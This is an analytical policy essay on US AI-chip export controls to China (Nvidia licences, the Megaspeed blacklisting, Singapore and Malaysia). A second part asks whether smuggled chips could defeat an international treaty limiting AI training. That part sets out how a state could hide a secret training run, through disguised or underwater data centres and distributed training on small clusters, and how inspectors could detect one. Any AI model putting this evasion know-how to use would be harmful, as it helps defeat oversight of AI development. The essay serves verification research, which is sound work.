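Realists start from the fact that no higher authority can make states keep their promises. Each government therefore looks after its own security and judges a deal partly by its relative gains, or whether it gains more than its rivals do. A chip sale that earns an American company billions may still be a bad deal for the United States if it strengthens China more. Strict realists treat each state as a single actor. That leaves out much of chip policy, in which exporters, ministries and legislators want different things, so a more useful version adds trade and domestic politics. On this view, a government enforces a rule when:

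g + p > c

Here *g* is what the government itself gains from enforcing the rule, *p* is the value of other governments' rewards for enforcing it and punishments for not enforcing it, and *c* is the trade, investment and domestic support the government loses by enforcing it.

Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula helps distinguish a government that is unwilling to enforce the rules from one that lacks the means. A government that is only short of inspectors should enforce more when it hires more of them. An unwilling one will leave known cases alone, then act when *p* or *c* changes, even with the same staff. The argument needs a test like this because anyone can find an interest that explains a decision after it has been made.

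### Chips as a bargaining matter in Washington

When the United States blocked unlicensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, and its rival AMD expected one of up to $800 million for a similar chip (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025)). The government reversed the decision in July, and in August it arranged to take a share of the companies' revenue from these sales, reported at the time as 15 per cent. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, objected that this gave the government a reason to grant licences. A White House spokesman replied that the arrangement could raise "historic revenue" while protecting national security (Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025)).

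In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales to China of the H200, which FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes as six times more powerful than the other American chips allowed there. This time the government's share was 25 per cent. Collecting it on exports was legally difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a statute bars the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from charging for licences. In January Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of advanced AI chips that are not for the American technology supply chain, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that chips bound for China must also pass independent tests in the United States. A chip made in Taiwan therefore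 has to enter the United States first, and the government can collect its share as an import duty.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). If all the approved chips had sold at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the government's 25% share of the revenue would have been about $6.6 billion, compared with BIS's 2026 budget of $235 million.

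| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Others | About 608,000 | 69% |

The Pentagon now lists all four named buyers as Chinese military companies. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Chris McGuire, the former White House official, calls it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the chips were for such companies. But *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records*, from the conservative news site RedState, notes that only Tencent was on the list when BIS made these decisions; the Pentagon added the other three in June. BIS therefore approved 17 per cent of the chips for a company that the Pentagon had already labelled military. RedState also reports that every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", including one to sell 40,800 H200s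 to a company that the New York Times has linked to Alice Huang's family.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that "very few shipments" of these chips to China had taken place, according to the South China Morning Post, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. So far the licences have mattered more as an offer to Beijing than as a source of computing power for China.

Licensing of this kind began before Trump's second term. Between November 2020 and April 2021, under both Trump and Biden, the Commerce Department approved 301 licences worth almost $103 billion for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, although both were on the Entity List. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* also reports BIS's warning that such figures are a snapshot and don't show what companies shipped.

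### The dispute over Megaspeed

Current and former Commerce Department officials told The Wire China (2025) that export controls had taken second place to trade negotiations. By November 2026 the department hadn't added a single company to the Entity List in more than a year, according to a CNN report relayed in Republic World's *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy*. The list needs constant additions because companies use shell companies to evade it, according to a letter the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July.

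White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act against Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* relays Axios's account that he resisted because listing the company could worsen trade tensions with China. On 5 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent allegedly asked him in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed wasn't on the list. The Commerce Department denies that this conversation took place. But Bessent then told CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had all wanted the company listed, and that Commerce "has the pen" (Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department*).

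The claim about Lutnick's motive comes from anonymous sources, and Bessent had an interest in blaming another department. The delay may also have had an innocent reason, since blacklisting a company can alert suspects in a criminal investigation. But Megaspeed already had reason to suspect an investigation, because BIS had inspected it in June 2025.

The timing of the eventual decision supports the realist argument. The New York Times published its first report on Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive on 29 October 2026. Within four weeks, BIS issued its rule on remote access and blacklisted Megaspeed. BIS hadn't yet received its budget increase, so extra staff can't explain the change. The difference was that doing nothing had become more politically damaging.

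Not all of the US government tolerated evasion. The Commerce Department, which controlled the licences and the blacklist, was more reluctant to act than prosecutors and most members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Prosecutors brought the Tampa and Super Micro cases while Commerce was licensing chips for China. In January 2026 the committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to tighten controls on chip exports, according to Roll Call (2026). By April it had approved several more bills, while the administration held back on significant new restrictions (Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026)).

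### What Singapore and Malaysia have to lose

Singapore accounts for about 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but uses only about 1 per cent of its chips. CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* explains that many multinational companies have bills sent to a Singapore office and goods delivered elsewhere. Most of the chips the US government worries about never enter Singapore.

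Singapore has investigated some of this trade. In February 2025, after an anonymous tip, police raided 22 locations and prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to Dell and Super Micro about who would use the servers those companies supplied. The servers went on to Malaysia. Law minister K Shanmugam said Singapore couldn't see what happened after that and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information (CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*). Police later gave Alice Huang a stern warning for misleading them about her role at Megaspeed and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of the company continues.

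On 24 November 2026, a day after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that he didn't want companies to use Singapore to get around them. He offered to share information and help America "do its own enforcement". He also said Singapore had asked Washington for information and that "not all of it was forthcoming" (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). If that is true, the United States was responsible for some of the failure to cooperate.

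A few days earlier, in Beijing, Wong had said that Singapore had "no control, no visibility" over the use of chips sent to other countries. This is true of a data centre in Johor, but the company that ordered the chips may have its directors, bank accounts and contracts in Singapore. Singapore's law on strategic goods already covers brokering as well as transfers, but its control list follows multilateral agreements, including those of the UN Security Council, and doesn't reflect American rules aimed at China. The government could ask Parliament to require brokers to keep end-user records for AI chips, but that would mean siding with Washington against China, a major investor. Wong called Chinese companies in Singapore a "tremendous plus" because they bring technology and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*.

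But Singapore also wants American chips for its own data centres and a reputation as an honest place to do business. On 17 November, the day after Washington announced that exports of advanced chips to Singapore would need a licence, Wong said his government could facilitate American inspections. The same day, one of his ministers met Kessler to discuss keeping "trusted access" to American technology (The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore had allowed such an inspection before and had begun its own investigation well before the new rule, so American pressure reinforced an existing interest.

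Malaysia gets construction work, electricity sales and rent from its data centres, and it has more to lose than Singapore if Chinese tenants leave, because it has more of the chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. But on 10 November 2026 its trade minister said that his ministry had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and had received no evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. Two weeks later, after BIS had put Malaysia under a licence requirement and blacklisted Speedmatrix, the government said it would advise data centre operators not to serve the company. By then the risk to Malaysia's own chip supply had increased, though the evidence available to the government may not have changed much.

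### Why Beijing leaves the resellers alone

China can enforce technology rules when it wants to. In April 2026 it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had already moved its headquarters to Singapore. It also cracked down on illegal CFC production within about a year of the scientific reports. China could therefore probably stop the open sale of B300 servers in Shenzhen but chooses not to. The trade breaks another country's law and brings China hardware it can't yet make.

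China has reasons to limit lawful imports of the same technology. Buying Nvidia chips can take orders away from Huawei, and Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Beijing has therefore pushed its AI companies towards domestic chips, while reportedly allowing them to buy some American chips to ease the strain, according to FDD.

A small, expensive black market fits both aims quite well. At $3 million a server, only buyers who badly need Nvidia's best chips will pay, and everyone else has a strong reason to try Huawei. The premium protects Chinese chipmakers much as a tariff would, except that the smugglers keep the money. Nothing shows that Beijing planned this, and the central government may have had no reason to stop local traders. Either way, China would gain little by helping the United States close the market.

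### Nvidia's interest in not knowing

A manufacturer receives the same price for a server whether the buyer keeps it in Malaysia or sends it to Shenzhen. Its liability for diversion depends on what it knew, and checking buyers more closely costs money and can reveal that it must drop a large customer. The incentive to avoid checking is weaker when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can then refuse an order and sell the chips to someone else.

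In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He blamed a complicated supply chain, said the diversion came from "our customers' customers' customer", and denied that Nvidia had knowingly taken part (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had told House members that he couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before BIS listed it. Huang said the company's general counsel decided this after somebody blocked some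 inspections.

Nvidia has also had unusual access to the people who make the rules. It gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, Trump holds millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. The timing doesn't show that the donation influenced the decision. Nvidia had argued for years that sales to China were in America's interest, and the administration may simply have agreed.

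The leadership crisis of November 2026 shows how much the American government has at stake in Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of several affairs, including one with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Jensen Huang says he didn't believe she was one. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for his return. He denies that the president pressured the board, but Trump told CNBC that its members were easy to persuade once the share price began to fall (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)). The shares rose 31.5 per cent on news of the reinstatement, adding almost $1 trillion to Nvidia's value.

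BIS blacklisted Megaspeed the same day. Washington was therefore willing to punish a customer in Singapore, but it had a strong reason to protect the American supplier because many American savers own Nvidia shares. Nvidia still isn't immune, since the Justice Department's investigation continues, and the company has created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on national security, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. But any administration would have to weigh the harm to investors from a penalty large enough to change how Nvidia does business.

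### Would lawful sales shrink the black market?

Supporters of licensed sales argue that a company able to buy an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. Some evidence for this comes from July 2025, when the market for smuggled B200s grew quieter after Nvidia said that H20 licences were coming. Licensing also lets the government know who the buyer is. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration also says the chips on offer are generations behind the latest ones.

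The problem with this argument is that lawful sales can shrink the black market only by giving China more computing power than the smugglers did. The approved chips come to at least 880,000 H100e, because each of AMD's chips counts as slightly more than one H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in all of 2025 is 480,000. Even if licensed deliveries on that scale had ended smuggling for a year, China would have gained a net 400,000 H100e or more. They probably wouldn't have ended it, because a buyer who wants Blackwells can't get them under these licences.

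Whether that is harmful depends on what China could have made for itself. Moolenaar argued in his letter about the H20 that the chip should be judged by how far it exceeds the best chip China can produce in volume, not by how it compares with the best American chips. He proposed a moving limit that would stay just ahead of Chinese production, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. American companies could then compete for ordinary customers without giving China an ability it lacked. This would do less to reduce smuggling, though, because the buyers who pay the highest premiums want much better chips.

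Trump's second stated reason for selling the H200 was to reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep American companies ahead (Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025)). But a government that sees dependence on foreign chips as a danger can limit purchases, as China has done.

### Do controls speed up China's own industry?

According to *Key takeaways from Huang's congressional testimony* (Ozimek, 2026), Jensen Huang told Congress that restricting American suppliers could help Huawei and other foreign companies develop competing technology and spread Chinese influence. White House officials reportedly took Huawei's progress seriously when they approved the H200. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a report that the officials found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72.

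Feith (2026), testifying in favour of controls before the Senate Banking Committee, put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. The two claims are compatible because Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 chips to match the 72 in Nvidia's NVL72, about 5.3 times as many. Huawei can therefore build excellent systems, but not many of them. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

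Which side is right depends on what limits Huawei's output. Chinese technology companies were already scrambling to buy Huawei's chips in April 2026, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment make it harder for Huawei to expand production. Extra demand can therefore do little to raise its output for the next few years. If Huawei instead had idle factories and too few customers, keeping Nvidia out of China would give it the orders it needed to grow.

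Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Companies that can't rely on Nvidia have to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, and may not switch back afterward. Guaranteed customers also make it safer to invest in new factories. China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, but the controls removed the main commercial argument against doing so. On present evidence, the controls slow China now and probably strengthen its industry later. There is good reason to accept that trade-off if you expect the most important advances in AI before 2030, and more reason to doubt it if you expect a contest lasting decades.

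### What this means for governance proposals

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can use the physical and industrial properties of chips to enforce prohibitions. The Megaspeed dispute contradicts the assumption, made in many proposals, that governments will enforce them neutrally. The agency that issues licences and blacklists companies belongs to a department that also handles trade, in a government that takes a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales. Such a regulator may enforce a rule firmly against a front company in Houston but hesitate to blacklist a customer if doing so could disrupt a summit.

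Some proposals, such as Avellar and Grunewald's register of chip owners, depend on help from the governments of transit states. Singapore and Malaysia don't regard enforcing American law as their job, but both became more helpful when their own access to chips was at risk. This record supports making access conditional on cooperation, as long as the United States and its allies still make the chips most in demand. It offers much less support for relying on goodwill or expecting China to help close a market that benefits it.

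American policy has also been too unstable for proposals that take years to carry out. The H20 ban lasted about three months, whereas secure meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop. The government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule days before companies had to comply and took another 18 months to replace it. Even Moolenaar, who welcomed the decision not to enforce the rule, wrote to BIS that the announcement left it unclear which checks TSMC and other chip manufacturers still had to make on foreign chip designers. A company deciding whether to spend money on compliance has to guess whether a rule will survive the next trade negotiation.

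The record supports the assumption that governments can act quickly once their interests change. It also shows that a rule is harder to trade away when several institutions can act on it than when only one minister can enforce it. Federal prosecutors brought cases while the Commerce Department hesitated, and a congressional committee published licensing data that the department had kept confidential. In December the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick refuses to testify on the 17th (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

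## Could hidden chips defeat an international limit on AI training?

Under a treaty to limit AI training, the United States and China would each want proof that the other was complying. No such treaty exists, but several groups have drafted or outlined one. Their plans rely mainly on controlling chips, so chips that smugglers have already moved would be a problem as soon as a treaty took effect.

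### What the proposals would require

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

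Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction, which would stop owners from reporting working chips as broken and keeping them.

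A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would act by consensus, including when approving challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites), so a suspected member might be able to block one. Penalties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the offender's AI project. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

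Other proposals set higher limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines a global chip registry, production quotas, checks on customers and hardware that stops at a fixed number of operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, gives the Pause Button's ceiling as 10^25 operations. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve. *How to Catch a GPU* gives Aguirre's ceiling as 10^27 operations, with a separate cap that limits clusters to about the speed of 100,000 H100s.

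A pause could also come later. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", which would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead of a negotiated cap. It argues that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. But a rival can sabotage only a site it knows about, so deterrence also depends on finding hidden chips.

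### Chips missing from an honest declaration

If China signed the MIRI draft and meant to comply, its officials would ask companies and universities what chips they owned, but some buyers of smuggled chips would not report them. American officials would check the answers against Nvidia's sales records, which would list the smuggled chips as being in Malaysia or Singapore. China's register would be incomplete even though its government had told the truth.

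Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China, a range that overlaps most of Epoch AI's. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so it doesn't help that smuggled chips are a small share of the world total.

Smuggled chips are only part of the stock that inspectors would have to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work could trace much of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports Plan A's more optimistic estimate that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would still leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million missing.

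An amnesty could bring some of these chips into the open. The MIRI draft allows governments to buy chips, or to house them in monitored facilities where the owners can keep using them. People who bought smuggled servers inside China have generally broken no Chinese law, but a truthful account of where the servers came from could help American prosecutors. More owners would probably come forward if they could register their chips without saying where they got them.

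Smuggled chips would be especially useful to a Chinese government that intended to cheat, because there is no sales record of them being in China. But the government would first have to gather them from many companies, laboratories and dealers, all of whom would know that their chips had been moved.

### How long a secret run would take

An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. For 10,000 H100s and a run of 10^26 operations:

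10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 290 days

With ten times as many chips, the run takes about 29 days. The table is based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the power used by servers, network and cooling.

| Size of run (operations) | 1,000 H100s (1.4 MW) | 10,000 H100s (14 MW) | 100,000 H100s (140 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, the MIRI ban | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
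| 10^25, the Pause Button ceiling | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27, Aguirre's ceiling | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues give times about 2.5 times shorter because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation.

Breaking the strictest limit would therefore be quick, but it wouldn't produce a leading model. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which 10,000 hidden H100s could perform in 12 days. Anyone can already download that model. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10^26 operations, among the largest published. A run of that size would take 10,000 H100s about four years, or 100,000 about five months. A secret project would also need chips for experiments and failed runs, so these times are minimums.

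### Ways to find a hidden data centre

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, close to the figure in the table. Scher and colleagues point out that satellites can see the transmission lines such a site needs, and that burying the lines would also involve visible construction. They suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. A government could avoid using the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity.

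A site with 10,000 H100s is harder to pick out by its power use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar steady demand. Foreign inspectors would also need the local power company's help to see the records.

Analysts can search satellite images without anyone's permission, and at this size they look mainly for cooling equipment. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. In one test, software that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed four smaller ones. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

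These results are for undisguised buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most undisguised sites with at least about 10,000 H100s, but couldn't rule out disguised sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies might do better.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that power and cooling would be manageable for a data center hidden on the seabed, and that heat sensors would probably miss it in deep or rough water. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common faults require somebody to replug or clean a part. Laying the power cable would also require one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships, and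 outsiders can track their movements. Teague and colleagues think a hidden data center is more likely to be underground or disguised as a factory.

Repairs matter on land too, because they require staff. At Meta's rate, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s would be interrupted about 1,400 times, or once every half hour with 100,000 chips. The technicians, suppliers and researchers would all know something, and any of them could talk. The MIRI draft therefore includes interviews, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of smuggling networks. Unlike satellites, an informant can also reveal a site that looks like an ordinary factory.

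### Would inspectors find it in time?

Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate large data centres within days or weeks. Their plan would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with 1,000 by day 10 and those with 100 by day 100, and leave the smallest until the second year. These targets depend on authorities cooperating, which a government hiding its own site would not do.

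In a simple model, a hidden training run is more likely to escape discovery if it uses more chips to finish sooner. If searchers have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a site in any month, a 290-day run on 10,000 H100s has about a 12 per cent chance of escaping discovery, while a 29-day run on 100,000 has about an 81 per cent chance. If the monthly chance of discovery is 5 per cent, those figures rise to 61 and 95 per cent. Nobody has measured the real monthly chance, and although the model uses the same chance for both sites, the larger one should be easier to find.

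The larger site looks safer for the cheater only because the calculation leaves out construction. If building the site and training the AI model together took 18 months, with a 20 per cent chance of detection each month, the chance of escaping detection would fall to about 2 per cent. Searchers should concentrate on the construction period, when trucks, cooling equipment and power lines are arriving. A government that had built its site before signing would have avoided most of this risk.

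A cheater might instead train a banned model at a declared site and claim that the chips were only answering users' questions. During training, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that software can detect this pattern in power readings taken at least twice a second. Most attempts to hide the pattern failed, and those that helped made the training slower or less effective.

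The researchers tested the method on five-minute periods at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a compliant site would set off about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would need to see many more alarms than that before accusing anyone. Some permitted work also resembles training. Still, Ansari had noted in April 2026 that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training by its power use, and this study begins to fill that gap.

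### What makes hiding easier over time

Better algorithms, which already weaken domestic thresholds, are also the biggest threat to a fixed international limit. Scher and colleagues cite a slower trend than Ball does, in which the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that trend continued for three years, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take about 3.7 × 10^24. A secret project with 10,000 H100s could train it in 11 days instead of 290. A project with 290 days would need only about 370 H100s, which would use half a megawatt.

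The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that such research has stopped, including some aimed at covert projects. But ideas are far easier to hide than data centres, and a single discovery can match years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

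Developers can also spread training over many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites periodically combine what their copies have learned. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by limiting the memory as well as the speed of an unmonitored cluster. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes for each weight, so one cluster could train a model with roughly 80 billion weights. To train a larger model, the sites would have to split it between them and exchange data much more often.

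Training a model of 80 billion weights may be enough to break the rule. One hundred sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10^24 operations in about 18 days if splitting the work between sites didn't reduce efficiency. At two bytes per weight, sending a full copy of the model over a one-gigabit connection takes around 20 minutes, so sites that exchanged copies every six hours would lose little time. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, so the same amount of computation improves the model less.

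INTELLECT-1, the model that Ball cites, shows what developers had openly achieved with decentralised training by 2024. Its training used about 6 × 10^22 operations, six times MIRI's monitoring threshold but only 6 per cent of its proposed ban threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 8,000 times larger. Decentralised training was therefore much closer to breaking a strict cap than to producing a frontier model, and developers have had two years since then to improve it.

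MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep a distributed training operation secret. MIRI is defending its own proposal, but its conclusion is plausible for large runs. A project with 10,000 H100s in clusters of 16 would need 625 sites, each with somebody to maintain it. A project with 20 such sites would be much easier to keep secret, and would take about three months to reach 10^24 operations.

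Chips made in China create a different problem because they never appear in Nvidia's sales records. Under the MIRI draft, a factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors couldn't track its output. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. The operator of a known factory could still underreport how many of its chips work. If half of them worked but the operator reported only 40 per cent, it could hide a fifth of the factory's usable output.

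If inspectors managed to track all new production, they would need to find hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. The secret stock could then only shrink as chips failed. But Ansari warns that secure on-chip meters could become widespread only around the time chipmaking stops being concentrated in a few companies. Inspectors under a treaty signed after that would have more factories to watch.

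### Is one secret project enough?

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, because nobody yet knows how to control it. If they are right, a treaty would fail if even one secret project in 100 went undetected, so they want to track down existing chips as well as new ones.

Some people would accept a limit that misses some chips, because a cheater would still have far fewer than everyone else. A project that managed to collect 300,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips would have about 1.5 per cent of them. If other governments discovered it, they could resume their own work with far more computing power, or sabotage the project. Plan A predicts that a small share of chips will stay hidden and recommends a deal anyway. On this view, a limit works if cheating is too slow to bring a decisive advantage before others can respond.

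The second view is more convincing early in an agreement, provided that the limit is well below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Nobody knows where that level is. If it were 10^27 operations with today's algorithms, a project with 10,000 hidden H100s would need eight years to reach it, although it could pass the MIRI limit in three days. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after a little over six years a run at the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations would be as dangerous as a run of 10^27 is today. A project with 1,000 hidden H100s could complete such a run in 29 days.

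More chips have a similar effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power keeps growing while both sides obey a pause, so a secret project could catch up with the paused frontier sooner. If the world's stock grew tenfold and 1.5 per cent still went uncounted, the hidden stock would grow from about 300,000 chips to 3 million. A five-year pause, as in Plan A, therefore requires inspectors to find a growing share of the chips, unless the agreement also limits production.

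Closer inspection also carries risks. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that each extra check may expose valuable secrets, while attempts to protect those secrets leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more checks. Smuggled chips would make these doubts worse. If American records showed 300,000 chips that China hadn't declared, Beijing might truthfully reply that it didn't know where they were, and Washington would have to decide whether to believe it. An agreement could collapse over that question even if nobody had started a secret training run.
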